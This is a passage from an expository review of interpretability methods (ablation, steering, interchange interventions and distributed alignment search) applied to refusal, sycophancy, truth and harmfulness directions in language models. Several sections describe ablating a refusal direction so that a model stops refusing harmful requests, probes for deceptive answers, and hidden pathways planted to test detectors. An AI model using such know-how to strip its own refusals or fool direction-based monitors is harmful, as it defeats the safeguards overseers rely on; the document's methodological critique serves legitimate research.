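Now suppose every harmful test prompt is about chemistry and no harmless one is. All the activations are then (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the difference-in-means direction is (1, 1)/√2. Ablating it turns both activations into (0, 0), which removes the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The model stops refusing, so refusal appears to depend on the whole direction, although the chemistry component is irrelevant.

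A harmful request that isn't about chemistry has the activation (1, −1). Its dot product with (1, 1)/√2 is zero, so the same ablation changes nothing and the model still refuses. The first set of prompts could not have revealed this, because harm and chemistry always occurred together. Ablating a random direction for comparison shows that the effect is specific to (1, 1)/√2, but not whether the harm or chemistry component caused it.

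Including all four combinations of harm and topic in equal numbers fixes this. The difference of means between harmful and harmless requests is then (2, 0), and ablating (1, 0) removes the behaviour on every prompt, while ablating (0, 1) never affects it.

A second version of the model, which refuses when c + z is positive, shows the opposite error. On the activation (1, 1), ablating c lowers the sum from 2 to 1, and the model still refuses. On (−1, −1), ablating c raises the sum from −2 to −1, and the model still complies. Someone who records only the answers would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use c, because z alone is enough to produce the same answers on these prompts. Recording the sum would show that it had halved, so it is useful to measure the model's probabilities as well as its final answers. A request where the two numbers conflict, such as (2, −1), would also reveal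 the dependence, because ablating c changes the sum from 1 to −1 and the model stops refusing.

### Checking whether the information is gone

Redundancy like this occurs in trained networks. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, ablating the direction of a trained probe and then training a new probe on the ablated activations. The new probe recovered essentially the original accuracy in every case reported for this check. In a transformer on the bracket task, the ablation reduced the model's task accuracy by almost a third, yet the new probe was still perfectly accurate.

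Jiang concludes that the size of the accuracy drop from ablating one direction doesn't show whether the model depends on the information. This is clearly right for a small drop, since the model may use another copy of the information. One pretrained network lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang ablated the probe's direction, but nearly all of it after INLP removed a whole subspace. That network's activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so ablation had little to remove.

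A large drop in the behaviour after ablation is more informative than Jiang allows. If the direction was found using separate data and ablating random directions has no effect, the drop shows that the behaviour depends on that component of the activations. It doesn't show how the model would behave without the concept, because the remaining activations still encode it. For the same reason, ablating one direction can't show that a concept is one-dimensional.

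To test whether two pretrained networks depended on the concept, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove directions until linear probes failed or the number of directions reached a preset limit. This reduced the networks' accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Retraining the probe takes little enough compute to do after any ablation. After a difference-of-means direction is removed, a retrained linear probe should fail at the layer and position where the direction was computed, but the information may survive at other positions or return in later layers.

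### Completeness and selectivity

A good erasure has to remove all of the target concept and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity, and measured both in BERT. Their task was subject–verb agreement, as in "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the erasure should remove the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of the nearer noun, "keys".

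To evaluate the interventions, they trained separate probes on sentences where the two grammatical numbers were statistically independent. After a complete removal, the probe for the subject should give singular and plural equal probability. If it gives singular a probability of 0.9, it is 0.4 away from an even split, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the other probe's output changes after the removal. If its probability for singular goes from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

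Every method tested traded completeness against selectivity as its strength increased. At the setting with the best balance in the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 on completeness and 0.78 on selectivity. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes the activation from singular to plural or back instead of deleting the subject's grammatical number. It scored 1.00 on completeness and 0.72 on selectivity. A nonlinear method that also aims for the opposite value scored 0.89 on completeness but only 0.40 on selectivity.

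Canby and colleagues take this as evidence against removal in general. A plural version of "the boy" exists, but no English sentence has a subject with no number, so the probes used to judge removal were not trained on anything like an erased activation. This also weakens the comparison, because a probe may behave erratically on unfamiliar input. The measure also gives a low score when a probe's answers are confident but random, even though such answers contain no information about the subject. The low completeness of removal is therefore partly a result of how they defined completeness. They also tested only one model and two binary properties.

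The two-coordinate model illustrates the trade-off between completeness and selectivity. When harm and chemistry always occur together, ablating the difference of means removes both, so the ablation is complete but not selective. If the model refuses based on c + z, ablating only c is selective but incomplete, because the model still has enough information to behave as before.

### The part of a truth direction that matters

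Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whose direction is only partly relevant. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements, and it always answered "True" or "False". Ablating the whole truth direction at one layer flipped 18% of the answers, so the output depended on it.

To find out which parts of the direction were responsible, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features, which they ranked in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction aligned with the probe. The other measured how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though just 0.6 would be expected by chance.

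Tiwari and colleagues then ablated the features in groups. The largest contrast was the one mentioned earlier, with flip rates of 27% for shared features, 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random features. The 27% rate came from removing 54 shared features, and removing 16 flipped 13%. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features still had a higher flip rate than probe-only features, but the gap was much narrower, at 12% versus 8.5%.

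Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped fewer answers than removing 16 shared features, even though the aligned features made up more of the activation's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%). The size of the intervention therefore doesn't explain the difference. Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. Removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6% of the answers, so a probe can help find what the model uses if the researcher considers activity as well as the probe's weights.

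The flips themselves are weak evidence about deception. Of the 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features made the model less likely to answer "True", whether or not that was correct. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one main task, whose true-or-false answers make flips easy to count. In open-ended text, removing the same features might have a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

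### Ablation as a routine check

Researchers who propose a direction for a safety-relevant behaviour often show that it detects the behaviour and that adding it changes the behaviour. In a 2026 post on an AI safety forum, an independent researcher proposed requiring a third check, ablation, which removes the direction. The researcher tested directions for refusal and sycophancy and found several that passed the first two checks but failed the third. In Gemma-2, ablating the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. In Llama-3, the difference-of-means direction for sycophancy passed the ablation check, but ablating a trained probe's direction had no effect.

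The post attributes the problem to differences such as length or formality that contaminate the difference of means. It suggests recomputing the direction after removing the largest source of variation within the groups. If the two versions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, the researcher ablates the original, and otherwise the new one. In Gemma-2, ablating the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points. In 17 of 22 cases, the procedure found a direction whose removal reduced the behaviour, and in the other 5 it gave a warning.

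These results are preliminary because the author chose the 0.80 threshold using the same 22 cases, which cover only two behaviours. The count therefore doesn't show how well the procedure would work elsewhere. The explanation is also incomplete, because removing the exact difference of means makes the groups' means equal along every direction at that layer and position, including the one that affects refusal. If the model still refuses, it may be using other positions or nonlinear information, or the ablation may have left both groups with a value that leads to refusal.

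*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies more of the necessary controls. It studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that sometimes "derails" on awkward requests, such as comforting a grieving friend in an overly cheerful tone. When it derails, the model neither complies nor refuses, and typically asks for clarification. The study computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 requests and removed this direction at all 80 layers on 50 others, then swapped the two sets. Derailing fell from 21 to 9 of 50 requests in one set and from 23 to 5 in the other.

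Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derails, although it changed the wording of more than 80% of the responses. The control intervention therefore affected the model but not this behaviour. It also matters to test on requests that were not used to find the direction. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of failures in medical language models, removing three directions cut a probe's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find them, but barely changed it on separate data.

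The derailing result is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the direction. It is weaker evidence about what the direction represents, because requests that derail the model may also be more ambiguous than the others. In support of this concern, a probe on the activations of a small model that never derailed could still predict, with 72% balanced accuracy, which requests would derail the large model. Testing whether the direction represents derailing or ambiguity would require ambiguous requests that don't cause derailing and clear requests that do.

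## Adding a direction to test whether it can produce the behaviour

Ablation tests whether a behaviour stops when a direction is missing. Steering tests whether adding the direction can start the behaviour on a prompt that wouldn't normally cause it. The experimenter picks a layer and some token positions, and replaces each activation h there with

h′ = h + αv

while the model runs. Here v is the direction and α is the dose. If v has length one, α is the distance the activation moves, and a negative α moves it the opposite way. To test a refusal direction, a researcher adds it while the model reads harmless requests and counts how many of them the model now refuses.

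### What a steering test should report

A refusal rate measured at a single steering strength is hard to interpret. Adding too little of the direction may have no effect even if the direction matters, and adding too much can make the output incoherent. A sound test therefore measures both refusal and coherence over a range of strengths.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested 14 doses between 0.4 and 100. At each dose, the steered model continued 16 neutral openings, and the researchers scored the continuations for fluency and for how strongly they expressed the concept. They combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low unless both are high. Scores of 1.0 for the concept and 0.1 for fluency give only 0.18. To avoid an inflated score, they chose the best dose on some openings and tested it on the others.

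As with ablation, random directions of the same length are a necessary control. The test should also measure effects on unrelated behaviour, because a supposed refusal direction that also makes a model answer "no" to factual questions affects more than refusal. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, compared directions at doses that disturbed unrelated Wikipedia sentences equally.

### Why a badly aimed direction can succeed

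Suppose refusal depends on a single axis in activation space, the unit vector u, and a harmless request lies a distance m short of the point where refusal begins. Adding αv moves the activation along u by α cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and u. The model therefore refuses once

α cos θ > m, or equivalently α > m / cos θ.

As long as θ is below 90 degrees, a worse angle only raises the dose. With m = 3, the doses are:

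| Cosine between v and u | Angle | Dose needed | Movement at right angles to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 6 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 30 | 29.8 |
| 0.016 (typical size for a random direction, 4,096 entries) | 89° | 192 | 192 |

A direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the axis that controls refusal is almost at right angles to it, but can still produce refusal at ten times the dose a perfectly aligned direction needs. This works only if the model still writes coherent text after its activation has moved 29.8 units at right angles to the axis, which it may not. In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, probe-like directions could be added at larger doses, but the increase was too small to make up for their poor alignment with the axis.

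Random controls can't rule out a direction that is poorly aligned with u. At a dose of 30, a random direction typically moves the activation about 0.5 units along u, and fewer than one in a billion would move it the required 3. A direction whose cosine with u is only 0.1 would move it that far, so it would beat every random control anyone is likely to run. Beating the controls therefore shows that v has a larger component along u than chance would give it, but doesn't show that v is u.

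The strength of the evidence depends partly on how the amount added compares with the range of values that ordinary prompts produce. In the earlier toy model, the harmful and harmless averages were 5 units apart along the direction. If adding 5 units to harmless requests causes refusals, the direction may well cause refusals in normal operation too. If refusals begin only at 50 units, the activations are off-distribution, and the result is much weaker evidence.

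Even adding an amount within the normal range doesn't show which part of the vector matters. Suppose again that harm and chemistry always occur together in the earlier two-number model, where the first number encodes harm, the second encodes chemistry, and only harm affects refusal. The difference of means is then (2, 2). Adding it to the harmless activation (−1, −1) gives (1, 1), the activation of a harmful chemistry request. The model refuses, although the chemistry component of the vector contributes nothing to the refusal.

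### Many vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a theorem about this ambiguity. A model's output is a list of logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. Adding a small push αv to the activation changes the logits by approximately αJv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) gives the change in each logit per unit change in each entry of the activation. If some nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, adding it has no effect on the output, to this approximation. So v, v + v₀, v + 2v₀ and infinitely many other vectors all have the same effect.

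Suppose the output depends only on the score 2h₁ + h₂. Adding (1, 0) raises the score by 2 and adding (1, −2) leaves it unchanged, so adding (2, −2) or (3, −4) also raises it by 2. An experimenter who sees only the output can't tell which of these vectors, if any, the model uses. In statistical terms, the steering vector is not identifiable.

The proof applies only where the linear approximation holds, so it doesn't cover large doses. It also assumes that some vector v₀ has no effect on any prompt, which is necessary for v and v + v₀ to be interchangeable everywhere. The paper doesn't justify this assumption. J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

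Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at the middle layer. They then added the same vector plus a random vector of length one perpendicular to it, and used text classifiers to compare the outputs on 100 new prompts. The trait scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible difference.

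They also compared the difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The scores may be similar only because both vectors had equally weak effects. This is a particular concern for the pair with a cosine of −0.54, since those vectors point in partly opposite directions.

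The random-vector test has a similar problem, because a random vector of length one has only a tiny component along any given axis and should change little even if the output is sensitive to many directions. When the paper also tested random vectors as long as the steering vector, they moved the logits 85–105% as far as steering did in Qwen and 54–84% as far in Llama. A vector satisfying Jv₀ = 0 would not have moved them.

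Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, between adding a random vector to v and replacing v with one. Adding changed the logits 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing did in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times as much in Llama. But replacing v with a vector of equal length, nearly at right angles to it, moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding that vector does. If the output were equally sensitive to both vectors, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, which is within the Qwen range.

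The experiments therefore show that the trait classifiers barely detect small random additions, not that most directions have no effect on the output. The arithmetic of angles still supports the narrower conclusion that successful steering with a vector doesn't show that the model uses that vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering can control behaviour effectively, but call the limitation "representational, not functional", meaning that effective control doesn't establish what the vector represents.

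### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found two directions that both produce refusals but have different effects in another task. They studied Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a chat model's input, a few fixed template tokens follow the user's request and mark where the reply should begin. They computed the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request, to get what they call the harmfulness direction, and at the last template token, to get the refusal direction.

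They chose these names after looking at cases where a model refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one. Llama-3, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company, and all three models complied with some harmful requests. At the last token of the request, the activations for these requests were on average closer to those of other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the last template token, they were closer to those of other requests that got the same response, although in Llama-2 this was true only in the later layers.

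Zhao and colleagues then added each direction while the models read harmless requests that they would normally answer. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%, each at its best layer. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding a large enough multiple of the harmfulness direction might still cause refusals through its small component along the refusal direction. Or it might change how the model assesses the request, which then leads to refusal. The refusal rate can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict more refusals.

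The reply-inversion task makes them predict different answers. The prompt describes what a user wants and asks whether it could cause harm, and the model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" is a typical refusal word, but here it is the correct answer for a harmless request. If a direction makes the request seem more harmful to the model, the answer should change to "Certainly". If the direction only promotes refusal, the answer should stay "No". In Qwen2, the usual results were:

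| Request | Intervention | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Stays "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Changes from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Stays "Certainly" |

Llama-3 behaved similarly on a differently worded question. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to change "No" to "Certainly". This suggests that the refusal direction partly controls whether a reply opens with a rejecting or an accepting word, regardless of the question.

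The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Zhao and colleagues applied the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token of the input, including the template, because it had almost no effect on the answers when added only to the request. That result supports their interpretation, since a direction that changed the assessment of harm should have affected the answers even then. But when they applied the refusal direction everywhere, a strong push towards "No" at the end could have hidden a change in the assessment. Applying both directions to the same tokens would separate the effect of direction from that of position.

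Even with this flaw, the task is a better test than a refusal rate. Two interpretations of a direction predict different behaviour on it, so the result can show that one of them is wrong.

### Why steering sometimes fails

When adding a direction does nothing, it is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't use it. Shafran and Geva give several other reasons why steering may fail. They measure a concept by the total probability q that the model gives to words expressing it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push, the change in q per unit of dose is approximately

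σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

Here r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others, σ is a standard deviation, and Corr is a correlation. Both σ and Corr are calculated across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability.

Shafran and Geva call σ(Jv) the capacity. It measures how strongly the later layers respond to adding the direction v, regardless of which words this makes more likely. If every logit rises by the same amount, no probability changes and the capacity is zero.

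Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.01 when q is 0.0001, so the same push has a fiftieth of the effect in the second case. A direction for refusal may therefore appear ineffective on a prompt where refusal was never a plausible reply. The correlation, called alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's words over others. A negative value means that the direction suppresses its own concept.

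Shafran and Geva tested this on 50 concepts in four models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, steering with differences of means on passages of web text. When responsiveness and alignment were high but capacity was in its lowest quarter, the effect was 84% smaller than when all three were high. Low responsiveness reduced the effect by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

Capacity and alignment also depend on the token at which the direction is added. In one test, the researchers added a direction for "green" at different tokens of the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at "green", seven tokens earlier, had an estimated 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of answering "green" as steering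 at the final token.

In a typical context, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, out of several thousand. This fits the idea behind the non-identifiability theorem, that many changes to an activation barely affect the output. But the sensitive directions varied with context, so two vectors with the same effect on one prompt may have different effects on another. Steering on varied prompts should therefore rule out some vectors that a narrow test can't tell apart.

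The study then used capacity to improve probes. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva averaged the output's sensitivity over many texts and kept up to 128 directions that affected the output most. They trained a linear probe as usual, but after every training step they projected its weights back into the space spanned by those directions. Compared with ordinary probes, the median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

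This suggests that ordinary probes often fail to steer because much of their weight lies along directions that barely affect later layers. That weight can still help detection, for instance by cancelling correlated noise. But the restricted probes often did only about as well as a plain difference of means, so the restriction mostly fixes a weakness of probes.

A failed steering test is more informative if the researcher also shows that adding other vectors of the same size, at the same layer and position, does change the output, and that the behaviour was reasonably likely to begin with. Otherwise the test may have had no chance of succeeding. The restricted probes, which Shafran and Geva call "causal probes", select directions for their effect on the output. Successful steering with these directions is therefore partly a result of how they were chosen, and is weaker evidence that the model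 normally uses them. Measuring a concept by a list of words also works less well for some concepts, because an answer that is deceptive or reflects awareness of being evaluated may contain no distinctive words.

### A control handle or a variable in the model

Joshi and colleagues say that successful steering establishes a control handle, meaning that the behaviour changes as α changes. The claim that the model "has a refusal variable" is stronger, because it means that v mediates refusal. A control handle might mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or change the behaviour through a shortcut that is never used in the model's normal computation.

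Joshi and colleagues found in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers that about half the claims used wording that could imply more than the method supported, such as saying that a model "encodes" a concept. Language models did most of the classification and generally interpreted the wording literally, so the figure reflects how readers might understand the claims rather than what their authors meant.

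One could argue that a developer needs only a vector that changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it refuse fewer harmless requests, whether or not the vector corresponds to an internal variable. Nanda and colleagues defend a similar view, that interpretability should be judged by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that such success justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test prompts and fail elsewhere. This seems right for safety uses, where the prompts that matter most may look unlike any in the test set. For a narrow use with constant monitoring, changing the behaviour may be enough.

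To close the gap, Joshi and colleagues ask for three more kinds of evidence. The vector should keep its effect on new kinds of prompts, its effect should be specific to a small part of the activation space, and interventions on it should combine with the rest of the model's computation as the proposed explanation predicts.

The harmfulness directions that Zhao and colleagues found don't fully pass the first test. In Qwen2, they computed a separate direction for each category of harm and subtracted it from the model's activations on requests involving hate, harassment or violence. The direction from that category made the model answer "No" to the harm question 100% of the time, but the direction from political campaigning did so only 32% of the time, and the average over all categories 52%. The refusal directions were much more alike across categories. The refusal direction for hate had an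 average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those from other categories, compared with 0.60 for the harmfulness direction. The model may therefore represent harmfulness with several related variables rather than one.

The third kind of evidence could come from testing whether harmfulness leads to refusal through the refusal direction. An experimenter could add the harmfulness direction to harmless requests while holding the value along the refusal direction at its usual level for harmless requests. If the explanation is right, the extra refusals should disappear, but the model should still answer "Certainly" in the reply-inversion task.

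## Exchanging values between prompts, and how such tests can mislead

An interchange intervention gives a direction the value that it has on another prompt. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and records the activation at one layer and token position. The model then runs on a base prompt, and the experimenter replaces its activation at that layer and position with

h′ = h_base + v(v · (h_source − h_base)),

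where v is a direction of length one. The new activation has the source's value along v and matches the base activation in every direction at right angles to v.

In the first toy model, v was (0.6, 0, 0.8). A harmless request with the activation (1, 1, 1) has the value 1.4, and a harmful one with the activation (3, 7, 4) has the value 5.0. Exchanging from the harmful request into the harmless one adds the difference, 3.6, along v:

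(1, 1, 1) + 3.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3.16, 1, 3.88).

This activation has the value 5.0, but the harmful request's 7 doesn't carry over.

Exchange comes closest of the three interventions to the definition of mediation, because it directly produces Y(x, M(x′)). The rise in the refusal rate over many such pairs is the natural indirect effect, and swapping base and source gives the reverse comparison. The two prompts in a pair need to match in topic and length, or the exchange may also transfer those differences. Exchanging between two harmless requests is a useful control, since it should leave the refusal rate unchanged.

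### Learning the direction from the exchange

The direction v can be a difference of means or the weights of a probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns v from the exchanges. The researcher starts with a simple algorithm the model might be using, such as "work out whether the request is harmful, and refuse if it is". For each pair of prompts, this algorithm determines what the model should output after the exchange. In this example, the model should refuse whenever the source prompt is harmful.

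Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a random direction v, exchanges the values along v between two prompts, and compares the model's output with the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent then adjusts v to make that answer more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests v on new pairs of prompts, and the share of pairs on which the model gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. DAS can also learn a subspace by rotating the activation space and exchanging the first k coordinates. Varying k is one way to estimate how many dimensions a concept needs.

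A probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use. DAS reduces this problem, because exchanging values along the direction v has to change the output. But the training favors any v that produces the right answer, whether or not the model normally uses it.

### A direction that passes every test

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a tiny network that shows what can go wrong. It takes a number x and computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x). Its output is the sum of these three entries weighted by (0, 2, 1), which is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

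The third coordinate carries x to the output. The first also contains x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second has a large output weight, but it is dormant, meaning that it never changes in normal use. Exchanging from x = 5 into x = 1 should change the output from 1 to 5. The possible exchanges include:

| Exchange along | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
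| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected coordinate with the dormant one. The two hidden activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the dot product of this difference with v is 4/√2. The exchange therefore adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

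That is the right answer, but the third coordinate is still 1. The output changed because the second coordinate became 2, a value that no input gives it. The exchange took the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate and used it to change the output through the second.

The other tests don't reveal the problem either. The value along v is x/√2, so a probe can recover x perfectly. Adding a multiple of v changes the output. Ablating v turns the activation into (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output zero for every x, so the output appears to depend on v.

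A difference of means would avoid this mistake. In this example it points along (1, 0, 1), because the second coordinate has the same average in both groups and so contributes nothing. The risk is mainly for directions found by optimising their effect on the output.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest standard version of GPT-2. The model has to complete a sentence that introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeats one of the names, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct completion is the other name, here Mary. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal showing whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name.

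Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the signal in two places between the writing heads and the reading heads. One was the residual stream after layer 8. The other was inside the feed-forward network (MLP) of layer 8, which processes each token position separately. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

The measure of success was the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the repeated name's. It averages about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as probable as the repeated name. An exchange that reduces the difference by 100% makes the two scores equal on average, and a larger reduction gives the repeated name the higher score on average.

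| What they exchanged | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The part of that direction that the name-copying heads read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

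Exchanging one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, but exchanging the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased the difference.

The MLP can contain such a direction because a matrix maps the 3,072 entries of its hidden activation to the 768 that are added to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later. About half of the learned direction lay in these dimensions, and that half distinguished the two kinds of sentence much better than the other half did.

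The case suggests three tests. A researcher can exchange the component's whole activation and check that the effect is similar to that of exchanging the direction alone. The researcher can also split the direction into the part that can affect later computation and the part that can't, then exchange only the first. If the direction carries the signal, most of the effect should remain. The third test measures how much activations vary along each part across ordinary prompts, because if the direction is misleading, they will hardly vary along the first part.

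The residual-stream direction did well on these tests. Later layers read every dimension of the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions read by the three main name-copying heads as a stand-in for the readable part. Restricting the direction to those dimensions preserved most of its effect. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which those heads' attention is most sensitive.

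Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches in the residual stream, because every update to a token position passes through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP. This is somewhat reassuring for safety concepts, since researchers mostly look for the directions that encode them in the residual stream.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, summarise them as arguing that such effects can still be meaningful, while Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, describe them as disputing how common the pattern is in practice.

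The toy network partly supports the first objection, as Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted. Its three coordinates are only one way to describe the hidden layer. If the axes are rotated so that v becomes one of them, the output in normal use is √2 times the value along v. Of the two remaining axes, one is disconnected and the other is dormant, and the original third coordinate is a mixture of the two. Under either description, the direction that carries the signal in the other description looks like the illusion.

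Exchanging values along either v or the third coordinate produces the full effect, so we can't use the definition of mediation to choose between them. The definition applies to a variable that has already been chosen.

The GPT-2 result could also mean that the MLP contains two real signals with opposite effects that normally cancel, and that exchanging along v changes only one of them. In the toy network, exchanging along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers the output by 4, which undoes the effect of exchanging along v.

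In their 2023 paper, Makelov and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in GPT-2. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in it, with an even stronger effect. They also argue that nearly every MLP between the writing heads and the reading heads should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if the model used all of them. A rotation that rescued the direction would also have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, though different components of a transformer seem to do different jobs. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation to check these arguments against.

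The random-weights result is the most convincing of these arguments, because if a direction exists regardless of what the MLP has learned, finding it is poor evidence about what it learned.

The two descriptions also make different predictions when the first and third coordinates don't match. On the activation (5, 0, 1), the value along v is the usual one for x = 5, but the output is 1. A monitor based on v would be wrong, while one based on the third coordinate would be right. This can't happen in the toy network, where a single input sets both coordinates, but it could in a language model given an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

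### Activations that no prompt produces

Every value an exchange inserts comes from a real prompt, but its combination with the rest of the base activation may still be unnatural, as (3, 2, 1) was.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily exchanging values can move activations outside their natural region. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (0, 1), both on the edge. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that enough exchanges will produce an activation outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

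They also found that three common methods, including DAS and steering with mean differences, produced such off-distribution activations. In each case, the altered activations differed more from natural activations than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

Moving an activation outside its usual distribution is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. For example, if a layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the unnatural part u satisfies Wu = 0, the layer's result is the same with or without u. Likewise, if later layers depend only on a value's sign, doubling the value makes no difference.

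Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates hidden pathways that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. Such a pathway may produce the expected answer and appear to confirm the hypothesis. It may also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being tested. For example, a hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model normally uses a direction to refuse, but not the claim that the direction can control refusals.

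Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a term to the DAS training that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the departures without lowering the accuracy of the exchanges. However, the term discourages all departures, not only the pernicious ones.

### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, so there is no way to measure how accurately a detector identifies them. Liu and Chen created known cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The planted units had thresholds above any value the test prompts produced, so they stayed inactive and the models' answers didn't change. An intervention that pushed later layers out of their normal range could activate them. If a successful intervention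 failed once the units were switched off, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

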